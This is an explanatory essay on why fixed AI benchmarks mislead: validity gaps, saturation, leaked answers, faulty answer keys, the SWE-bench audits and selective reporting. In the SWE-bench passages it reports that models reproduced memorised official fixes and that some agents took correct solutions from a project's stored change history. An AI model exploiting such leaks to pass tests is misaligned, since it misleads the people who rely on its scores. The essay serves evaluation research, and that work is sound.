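# Limits of static benchmarks and the case for testing AI systems in their domains of use

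## What a fixed benchmark is and what its scores are taken to show

An AI benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that every system receives the same fixed set of questions or tasks and the same fixed rule scores its answers. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. Customers and journalists read them as evidence of what the model can do, and lawmakers have started to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 papers critical of benchmarks, notes that benchmarks will matter a great deal when the European Union decides which general-purpose models carry systemic risk under its AI Act.

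Whether a good score shows that a system is fit for a particular job, such as advising patients or driving a car, depends on how the score is produced.

### The parts of a benchmark

A static benchmark has four parts. The items are the questions or tasks, such as a multiple-choice question or a bug to fix in a program. The grader marks whether each answer is right or good, and may be an answer key, a program that runs the submitted code, a human expert or another language model. An averaging rule combines the marks into one number, and a leaderboard ranks the systems by that number. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, describes the result of every evaluation as a table with a row for each system and a column for each item. The usual score is the average along a row.

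The averaging rule can change a benchmark's result completely. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) presents a benchmark of 615 business questions, each with its own rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer that has no single correct form. The standard score is the average share of criteria met per question. A second score is the share of questions on which the answer meets every criterion. A system that met nine out of ten criteria on every question would score 90% by the first rule and zero by the second. Both rules give all 615 questions equal weight.

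Fixed sets became the standard tool because they are cheap and repeatable, and their scores can be compared across systems. Once people have written the items and the grader, a run needs no further human labour, so developers can repeat it throughout training to check progress frequently. Every system faces the same items, so none gains an advantage from easier questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly says in its 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that automated benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, though they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

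### A short history

The practice took hold in speech recognition. By the mid-1980s funders had grown wary of a field that promised more than it delivered. In response, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, proposed stricter measurement and enlisted NIST to build shared sets of recordings. One of them, TIMIT, contained 6,300 utterances by 630 speakers. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, quotes the researcher Kenneth Ward Church, who called the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and said that people who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) instead reports that poor results on a 1987 DARPA benchmark helped bring on the funding drought. The textbook's account is more likely, since Wayne's programme dates from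 1986 and responded to a drought already under way.

Image recognition benchmarks came next. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1998, had an informal leaderboard, and the best method on it soon had an error rate below 1%. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and MNIST is now a textbook case of saturation, which occurs when leading systems score too close to the maximum for a test to distinguish them. The ImageNet challenge, which ran yearly from 2010 to 2017, required systems to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 10% and started the deep-learning boom. Later, MMLU tested language models with 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. More recent benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that use tools over many steps. WebArena has 812 tasks on websites, and SWE-bench consists of real faults that users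 reported in open-source software.

Fixed benchmarks have a good record of ranking methods. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that the order of models on ImageNet largely held on other image datasets, but their accuracy figures did not. A reliable ranking is enough for a research group choosing between two methods, but a hospital deciding whether a system is good enough needs the accuracy figure itself to hold outside the benchmark.

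### From an exam mark to a decision

Consider an AI system that advises patients how urgently to seek care. Someone types in their symptoms, and the system tells them to call an ambulance, see a doctor today, book an appointment or stay at home. Such products exist: OpenAI launched one in January 2026, the subject of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Suppose that the developer of an imaginary system of this kind reports a score of 90% on a medical licensing exam, 450 questions right out of 500, and that a health service must decide whether to offer it to the public. Getting from the score to "safe to deploy" takes a chain of claims:

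1. The system gave the right answer to 450 of these 500 questions.
2. It would also get about 90% of new questions of the same kind right.
3. It does so because it has sound medical judgement, including judgement about urgency.
4. It would apply that judgement equally well to the messages that real patients send.
5. The mistakes it still made would be ones that patients can survive and the health service can afford.
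6. Patients would understand the advice and act on it sensibly.

The exam is direct evidence only for the first claim, and only if its answer key is correct. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a measurement supports an inference only together with further assumptions, and that more ambitious inferences need stronger assumptions. It adopts the view from educational testing that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same 90% score may be good evidence that the system knows medical facts but poor evidence that patients will be safe with it.

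Two kinds of validity matter most here. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or property it claims to measure, and the third claim requires it. Predictive validity is the degree to which test results predict later performance in real use. A test can have one without the other. For example, an exam might measure medical knowledge very well but be a poor predictor of the advice patients get, if most bad advice has causes other than ignorance.

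### The score and the quantity that matters

The gap is easier to see in symbols. Let $m$ be the model, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the items, $y_i$ the correct answer to item $i$, and $s$ the grader, which returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The benchmark score is

$$B(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(m(x_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad x_i \sim P_{\text{test}}.$$

The last part is the assumption that the items are random draws from a larger population of possible questions, $P_{\text{test}}$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this assumption to attach a margin of error to a score. For 450 right answers out of 500, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 500}$, or about 1.3 percentage points, so the rate in the larger population plausibly lies between 87% and 93%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) calls accuracy on the fixed questions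 "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the population "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

What the health service cares about is a different quantity. Let $z$ be a real case, with the patient's condition, words and circumstances. Let $a_S(z)$ be what the patient ends up doing after consulting the deployed system $S$, and let $c$ be the cost of the harm and waste that result from the system's errors. The expected cost per case is

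$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{\text{use}}}\big[\,c\big(z,\, a_S(z)\big)\,\big],$$

and lower is better. Almost every symbol has changed. Real cases have replaced exam questions, a cost has replaced a right-or-wrong mark, a patient's action has replaced a model's answer, and the whole product has replaced the model. More items would narrow the margin of error around $B$. They would bring it no closer to $D$, a point that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* makes about statistical refinements in general.

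### Where the two come apart

Faulty items or graders can make a benchmark score misleading. ImageNet allowed a system five guesses per photograph and counted the answer as right if any guess matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that, for a photograph labeled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks, while a list of other schnauzers plus the mailbox and street sign in the picture earns nothing. Exam answer keys also contain errors, and audits have found faulty items in some of the best-known coding benchmarks.

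Contamination occurs when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. Older benchmarks came with a training set, and researchers could at least keep the test items out of it. Language models learn from vast amounts of web text, and as Hardt observes, an evaluator generally does not know what a given model has seen. A licensing exam with practice questions all over the internet is an obvious candidate for contamination. A model that has memorised them can score 90% repeatedly, which makes the result seem reliable, and still fail on a new question.

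Medical boards wrote their exams for people. A student who passes has also spent years on wards, so examiners can assume the student has skills that a language model with the same score may lack. According to *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), researchers adopted these exams partly because they tend to think of the models as human, and the resulting scores implicitly suggest general clinical skill. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object more broadly to treating any finite set of items as a measure of general ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to display everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

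Exam questions differ from the enquiries patients make. The examiner has chosen the relevant facts, stated them in medical language and made sure that one option is best. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters because it seemed embarrassing or trivial, and may not know their own blood pressure. Examiners also favour instructive diseases, while much of what people ask about at home is minor. The system could get 90% of exam questions right and a much smaller share of real enquiries, even if the exam itself is sound.

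A plain average score counts all errors equally, even when some do far more harm than others. Suppose two systems each assess 100 patients, ten of whom have emergencies. System A sends ten people with minor complaints to hospital unnecessarily and gets the rest right, scoring 90%. System B tells five of the emergency patients to wait and gets the rest right, scoring 95%. If a missed emergency does a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary trip, A's errors do 10 units of harm and B's do 500, although B has the higher score. A similar problem occurs in weather forecasting. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the standard metrics of WeatherBench, the main benchmark for machine-learning forecasts, often penalise errors on storms and other rare, high-impact events too lightly. Leading models can score well with smooth, blurry long-range forecasts that hedge against uncertainty.

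In the patient-advice example, the outcome depends on the patient as well as the model, because the patient decides what to mention and whether to believe the reply. *ChatBench* (2025) compared how accurately language models answered questions alone with how accurately people answered the same questions with a model's help, and the two sets of results correlated only weakly. A model's score when working alone was therefore a poor guide to which questions people would get right with its help. The experiment was also simpler than the patient's situation, since its questions had fixed answers and nobody was ill or frightened.

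### The model and the system around it

The exam score usually measures only a model, the trained network that turns an input into an output. Patients use a system, which adds standing instructions, tools and documents the model can consult, any safety filters, and the screen on which the reply appears. ChatGPT Health, for example, lets users connect wearable devices and upload lab results, as Mount Sinai describes, and multiple-choice questions involve neither. These other parts can improve the system's answers, for example by looking up current guidelines, or worsen them, for example by cutting off a long account of symptoms. For agents, the effect is large enough that each row of Stanford's results table usually covers a model plus its scaffold, the software that manages its tools and its recovery from errors.

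### Tests that start from the domain

The alternative is to begin with the intended use and work back to the test. An operational domain is the setting in which a system works, including its users, tasks, tools, conditions and the consequences of error. For the patient-advice system, it would include frightened parents at two in the morning, people who write in a second language, and the local ambulance service and its waiting times. A domain-grounded test derives its tasks, conditions and scoring from a named operational domain. NIST has moved in this direction with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own goals. NIST's ARIA programme also includes field testing, in which human users work with a system in realistic conditions (GovCIO Media, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*).

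Many such tests are built from scenarios. Each scenario describes a user, their goal and their circumstances, and sets a standard for good behaviour. For example, a man of 58 has had pressure in his chest since dinner and wants to know whether it can wait until Monday. The system meets the standard if it tells him to call an ambulance. A stress test varies or worsens the conditions of a scenario to find where the system fails. The man might add that his wife thinks it is indigestion, or mention the chest pressure only in his third message, after two about heartburn tablets. He needs an ambulance in every version, so a change in the advice exposes a weakness that testing only one version could have missed.

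If a domain-grounded test is a fixed set of items with an answer key, its items can leak and its graders can err, as with any other fixed benchmark. Realistic scenarios alone don't establish predictive validity, which requires comparing scores with results from actual use. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a review of medical benchmarks, includes that comparison among its criteria. A benchmark gets no points if its developers ignore the link between scores and clinical performance, one point if they only discuss it in theory, and two if they offer at least preliminary evidence, such as a small clinical validation.

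## How test sets lose their value: saturation, leaked answers and faulty marking

A static benchmark becomes less useful over time. As systems improve, the best ones cluster near the top score. Copies of the questions and answers spread across the web and into the data developers use to train new models. Some items also had a wrong answer key or an unreliable grader from the start, and these faults matter much only once scores are high.

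### Crowding at the top

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that specialists answer correctly and most other people do not. On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's independent leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond*, with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. One question is worth about half a percentage point, so a question and a half separates first place from third. The standard error is about 1.5 points for a 95% score on 198 questions and about 2.2 points for the difference between two such scores. By the usual 95% rule, one system would need a lead of more than four points before luck became an unlikely explanation. Comparing the systems question by question would narrow that margin, but probably not to three-quarters of a point. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Anthropic also calls GPQA Diamond saturated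 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which scored 94.1%, and plans to stop reporting it.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this reasoning into an index. They take the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, and divide the gap by its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}(s_1 - s_5)}, \qquad S = \exp(-R^2).$$

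When the gap is small compared with the noise, $S$ is close to 1 and the benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading models. Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 had an $S$ of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation.

The count of "nearly half" depends heavily on how the study computes noise. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis, the study treats a test with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so GPQA Diamond would count as 14 questions. Using the true number of questions moves more than four in five benchmarks into a different one of the study's five saturation bands, but barely changes their order. The comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the count. Larger test sets and those curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the simple comparison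 by age was not statistically significant.

If a benchmark is valid and its items are sound, saturation is good news, because the many systems scoring near 100% have mastered the task. But few benchmarks have a true ceiling of 100%.

### When the remaining mistakes are in the answer key

Let $e$ be the share of items with a faulty key or grader. Let $a$ be a system's accuracy on the sound items, and $g$ the share of faulty items on which its answer happens to earn the mark. Its score is then

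$$B = (1-e)\,a + e\,g.$$

Suppose that the answer key is wrong for 25 of a test's 500 items. System A gets 470 of the 475 sound items right and matches the wrong key on five of the others, for a score of 95%. System B gets 465 sound items right and matches the wrong key on 15, for 96%. System B ranks first although it makes twice as many mistakes on the sound items. Ten extra marks for matching wrong answers can decide the order near the ceiling, where scores are close together, but they would matter little between systems scoring 50% and 70%.

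*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the Stanford AI Lab, distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading errors, such as a program marking "$4.00" wrong because the answer key has "4". Checking thousands of specialist questions by hand costs too much, so researchers look for statistical signs of faulty questions and send only the suspect ones to experts. The paper applies this method to nine benchmarks.

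Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a model from educational testing. The probability that system $m$ gives the keyed answer to item $i$ is

$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $\theta_m$ is the system's ability, $b_i$ the item's difficulty and $a_i$ how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. The lower limit $c_i$ allows for guessing, and $d_i$ is the chance that an arbitrarily strong system agrees with the key. On a sound item, agreement rises with ability. On a mislabelled one it often falls, because stronger systems find the true answer and lose the mark. The method therefore fits each item twice, once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$, and flags it if the second version explains the answers better.

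One study ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 200 most suspicious items, weighing the opinions of several other strong models, and judged that 95% had a wrong label. This method would miss any mistake that all the models share. Some of the errors are obvious without expert knowledge. In one item, the answer marked as better says that in Japanese business etiquette, women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Automatic labelling rules produced many of the errors. Others were copied from older benchmarks, because developers often build new test sets from existing ones.

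Harder benchmarks also have faulty answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics items from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, and found that the official answer was wrong or physically impossible in 16 of them. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting the exam raised the scores of leading models by 7 to 10 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the items that had been faulty.

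FrontierMath, a set of research-style mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, had far more errors than first estimated. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put known, uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected release a month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores went up but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Even a very faulty answer key can leave the ranking mostly intact while the systems are still far apart, but it cannot give the right percentage for each system.

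### How answers leak, and how to find out

Few developers set out to train on a test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, lists the usual ways test questions get into training data. Web pages quote benchmark questions, public datasets include the test portion by mistake, and developers generate artificial training material from benchmark problems. An agent can also find the answers by searching the web during the test, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls search-time contamination.

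If a model could solve 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test, it scores $0.75 \times 60\% + 25\%$, or 70%. Every developer collects different data, so the gain varies between models and distorts their ranking too. However, *Excess Separability* (2026) cites experiments in which models had memorised test items but answered them no better. It distinguishes memorisation from exploitation, in which the memorised item changes the answer.

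The most direct way to detect a leak is to search the training data. The K2-Horizon team looked for any run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that a document shared with a benchmark question, extended each match as far as it would go, and gave more weight to rare phrases. They then deleted the flagged documents in full. They acknowledge that this kind of search misses paraphrased or translated questions. It also requires access to the training data, which only the developer has for most leading models.

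Outsiders have to infer a leak from the model's behaviour. One test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the published order of a benchmark's items and to a shuffled order. A model that has never seen the benchmark should not favour the published order, so a clear preference for it shows that the file was in the training data. *Excess Separability* notes that this test cannot detect items that leaked one at a time or in reworded form. Another test checks whether even the rarest words of an item are suspiciously predictable to the model. It works on exact copies but less well on paraphrases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method covers every kind of contamination.

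Investigators can also ask the model to reproduce something it could know only from the test, such as a missing answer option or the official solution. Success is strong evidence that the model has seen the test, but it doesn't measure how much that raised the model's score.

Fresh matched items come closer to measuring that. The evaluator rewrites each question so that the answer changes while the difficulty stays about the same, then compares the two scores. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the rewritten set. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports such a test on CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. Most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs had turned up in the training data. The team rewrote 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos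 Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the rewrites, according to *Section 6*, an online digest of the card. Two models from other companies also did slightly better on the rewrites. The leaked answers therefore seem to have helped little. However, with 100 items the standard error of each score is nearly four points, and if the rewrites were slightly easier than the originals, they would hide a modest gain from memory.

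### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, suffered from saturation, leaked answers and faulty marking together. Each task starts from a reported fault that the developers of an open-source Python project later fixed. The system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own repair. Hidden tests then grade the repair. Some failed on the old code and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own repair, so an equally good but different repair can fail them.

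OpenAI tried to remove such cases in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it with every major release. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

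OpenAI selected 138 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks. In 49, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One task asked for support for Python's type hints in a diagram tool, but its tests tried to import a function named `get_annotation`. That name came from the official repair, and any solution that used a different one failed. In 26 more tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three faults that the original developers had fixed together. The remaining seven tasks had assorted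 problems.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the audited tasks, which had frequent failures and so were the most likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and that is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. It is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimated earlier.

If the 82 tasks had been impossible, no system could have scored above 83.6%. In June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so even if it solved every other task, it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. Some of the flaws were evidently not fatal, and a strong model may learn to guess what the developers of well-known projects would have written. It may also have memorized what they wrote. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task did not ask for. In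 its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out details they should not have known. For some tasks, each model could reproduce official repairs or the wording of task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash supplied the full change to a username check, including the line numbers. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting them and asked other developers to do the same. Its evidence for exposure is strong, but it did not estimate how many points the exposure added.

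In the April card, Anthropic had a Claude-based auditor compare every repair with the official one and estimate the probability of memorisation. At the chosen setting, the auditor flagged between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each SWE-bench version. Removing them cut Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. This is good evidence that the newer model was better, but weaker evidence about the absolute score. The auditor looked mainly for copied code and comments, so it might miss cases where a model merely remembered the name of a required parameter.

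OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built to resist leaks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks in 41 code collections. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who reuses the code to share their own code on the same terms. Scale expected this to deter developers from training on it. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of start-ups. The tasks were also longer, and the best models of the time solved about 23% of the public set. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety announced the same switch for its public dashboard.

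*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, carried out with help from Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one case, the tests required the wrong behaviour because the project's developers wrote them before noticing their own mistake.

Over eight months that began before this warning, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Part of that rise came from looser test conditions rather than better models. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when Scale stopped each attempt after 50 steps and capped its cost. It scored 41.8% with up to 250 steps, no cost cap and a high reasoning setting. By that comparison, the looser conditions could account for almost a third of the increase.

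In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit. An automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each one inside the project's code, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* settles on about 30% and groups the faults into four kinds:

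- Overly strict tests demand a particular implementation that the task never specified, as with `get_annotation`. They fail correct work and lower the score.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that no reader could reasonably infer. These also lower the score, except for a model that remembers the original repair.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete work passes and the score rises. The LessWrong audit found one task in which users had to be able to register without an email address, and every test supplied an email address.
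- Misleading prompts contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that called for one space where the hidden test expected two. A system that followed the instructions failed.

The errors do not cancel out. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so a score of 80.3% includes at least ten points from broken tasks. Lenient tests can explain some of those points, and others may come from copying. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro in June after finding that some models took the correct solution from the project's stored history of changes. Epoch AI deletes the later part of that history before running SWE-bench Verified.

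OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and this time named no replacement. It had a commercial interest in doing so, since its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on Pro against 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. But others had found similar faults. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which has its own interest as the maker of a competing test, judged that Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the attempts it reviewed. The LessWrong author had no evident stake and warned of problems five months before OpenAI did.

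### Which scores reach the leaderboard

Even a sound benchmark can give a misleading picture if developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model on GPQA Diamond and reports the best score. With a standard error of 1.5 points and independent errors, that score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, which is more than the whole gap between the leading models. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which would reduce the inflation.

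Direct evidence of such inflation is mixed. Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores that developers reported with scores from its own runs, using one model per company. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch measured 84.8%. For Qwen 3, the reported score was 71.1% and Epoch's was 70.7%. Mistral reported a score 2.7 points below Epoch's. None of these differences is statistically significant. The comparison covers one benchmark and only models that the companies chose to release, so it does not show how many unreleased versions they tried.

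Larger discrepancies come from the conditions of the test. When OpenAI announced its o3-mini model, it reported two FrontierMath scores, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a commenter from Epoch AI reports that Epoch AI's own run reached 11%, and suspects that the higher score relied on some mix of extra computing power, tools and majority voting that the public could not use. Both scores may be accurate, but a reader who remembers only the higher one will expect too much of the product. Epoch AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified also rose significantly in February 2026 when it changed its setup. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that the many choices involved in testing make any two scores hard to compare.

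A leaderboard's rankings also depend on which tests its makers choose. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its coding index, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73, although neither product had changed. There was a good reason for the swap, but a buyer who had consulted the index a week earlier would have seen Claude Code ahead of Codex.

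### What the repairs can fix

Benchmark makers have several remedies, and each works on some of the defects and leaves others alone.

| Repair | Saturation | Leaked answers | Faulty marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed items | Helps only if the new items are harder | Removes them until the new items spread | Every batch needs checking again |
| Private items | Little effect | Makes leaks less likely | No effect, and fewer outsiders can find mistakes |
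| Generated variants | Little effect | Reduces the value of memorised answers | Can add faults or copy old ones |
| Harder questions | Restores the gaps for a while | No effect | Often makes it worse |
| Audited items and graders | Makes small gaps more meaningful | No effect | Reduces it |

Refreshing a test means replacing its items with ones written after the models finished training. *EvalSafetyGap* classes this as prevention that requires constant maintenance. Refreshing also gives up an advantage of fixed sets, which is that scores from different years refer to the same questions.

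Keeping test items private protects against copying, but the answers can still be wrong, as with FrontierMath's unpublished problems. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but they compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones, so their result does not rule out a sizeable benefit from privacy. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones. Leaked answers to the public tasks could explain the gap, but so could harder code in the private ones.

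Variants can be generated in large numbers. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three leading models could guess missing parts of test items. The models succeeded far less often on newly generated questions than on existing public ones, and the paper attributes the remaining successes to patterns in the generated answer options. The method does not suit all material. According to *Section 6*, Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, because many of the images were in its training data through textbooks and homework sites, and it could not easily write variants of equal difficulty.

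Harder questions separate the scores of different systems again, but more mistakes get through because only a few people can check answers at the edge of a field. This has happened with both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath.

DeepSWE combines several fixes for these problems. Its makers wrote 113 tasks from scratch, kept the solutions out of the public projects and, as Epoch AI describes, wrote each grader by hand to check what the program does instead of how someone coded it. Agents work without internet access. At its launch in May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 16 points ahead of the next system. But writing tasks and graders by hand keeps a test small. At 70% on 113 tasks, the standard error is over four points, so it will be hard to tell the leading systems apart once their scores are close.

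Even repairing a test perfectly would not change what it measures. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, describe SWE-bench Verified as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. A version with secret tasks and faultless graders would measure the same narrow skill more accurately, but it would not show whether a project's maintainers would accept the resulting code. Similarly, 500 new, secret and carefully checked licensing-exam questions would give the health service a score it could trust for its patient-advice system, but no evidence about how the system answers the messages patients actually send.

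## Whether benchmarks measure the abilities they name

Benchmarks are usually named after an ability or trait, such as reasoning, medical knowledge or bias, and readers take the score as a measure of it. In the patient-advice example, this is the step from "the system answers new exam questions correctly" to "the system has sound medical judgement".

Raji and colleagues' 2021 objection to "general" benchmarks strongly influenced the current debate over such labels. Much of their evidence concerned how the benchmarks' makers had picked the tasks. GLUE's makers wanted their collection of English-language tasks to measure general language understanding. They asked colleagues informally for ideas, got 30 proposals and screened them partly for practical matters such as licences and awkward formats. No theory of language understanding guided the choice, and the final set did not properly cover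 negation. ImageNet's makers took its categories from a database of English words. In the 2011 version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Even so, in January 2021 Microsoft called a model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, a milestone "toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues wanted benchmarks to stick to concrete, well-defined tasks, and did not think adding more tasks would help. They proposed that researchers study broader abilities through audits, purpose-built test suites and error analysis. Their argument shows that benchmark makers had given little reason to believe that the benchmarks measured the abilities they named. A haphazard set of tasks might still measure language understanding fairly well, but checking whether it does requires evidence from the scores.

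### Three checks from psychology

Psychologists have long had this problem because they cannot measure depression directly, as a thermometer measures temperature. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa and colleagues use the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s, to explain the usual checks of construct validity.

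Tests of the same thing should agree, which psychologists call convergence. People who score high on a depression questionnaire should also seem depressed to a psychiatrist who interviews them. Tests of different things should agree less, which is called discrimination. If the questionnaire scores followed vocabulary scores as closely as they followed the psychiatrist's judgment, the questionnaire might mostly measure reading skill. Tests also shouldn't agree just because they share a format. Some people tick the extreme answer on any form, which can make scores on a depression questionnaire and a sociability questionnaire agree.

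In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined these checks in one table. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and correlate every measurement with every other. Suppose a depression questionnaire correlates at 0.7 with a depression interview and at 0.3 with a sociability questionnaire. Those figures support the questionnaire as a measure of depression. If the figures were swapped, the questionnaire would mostly measure how people fill in questionnaires.

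The checks also need a theory of which traits belong together. In people, reasoning ability correlates with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) cites studies in which language models did very well on reasoning tests and very badly on working memory tests. Either the tests are poor or the theory, which is based on people, does not fit the models.

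### How often benchmark makers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. To choose their items, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easily available, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

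Convenience sampling can narrow a test without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that people can work with on paper, so a benchmark built from AIME questions provides little evidence about arithmetic with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

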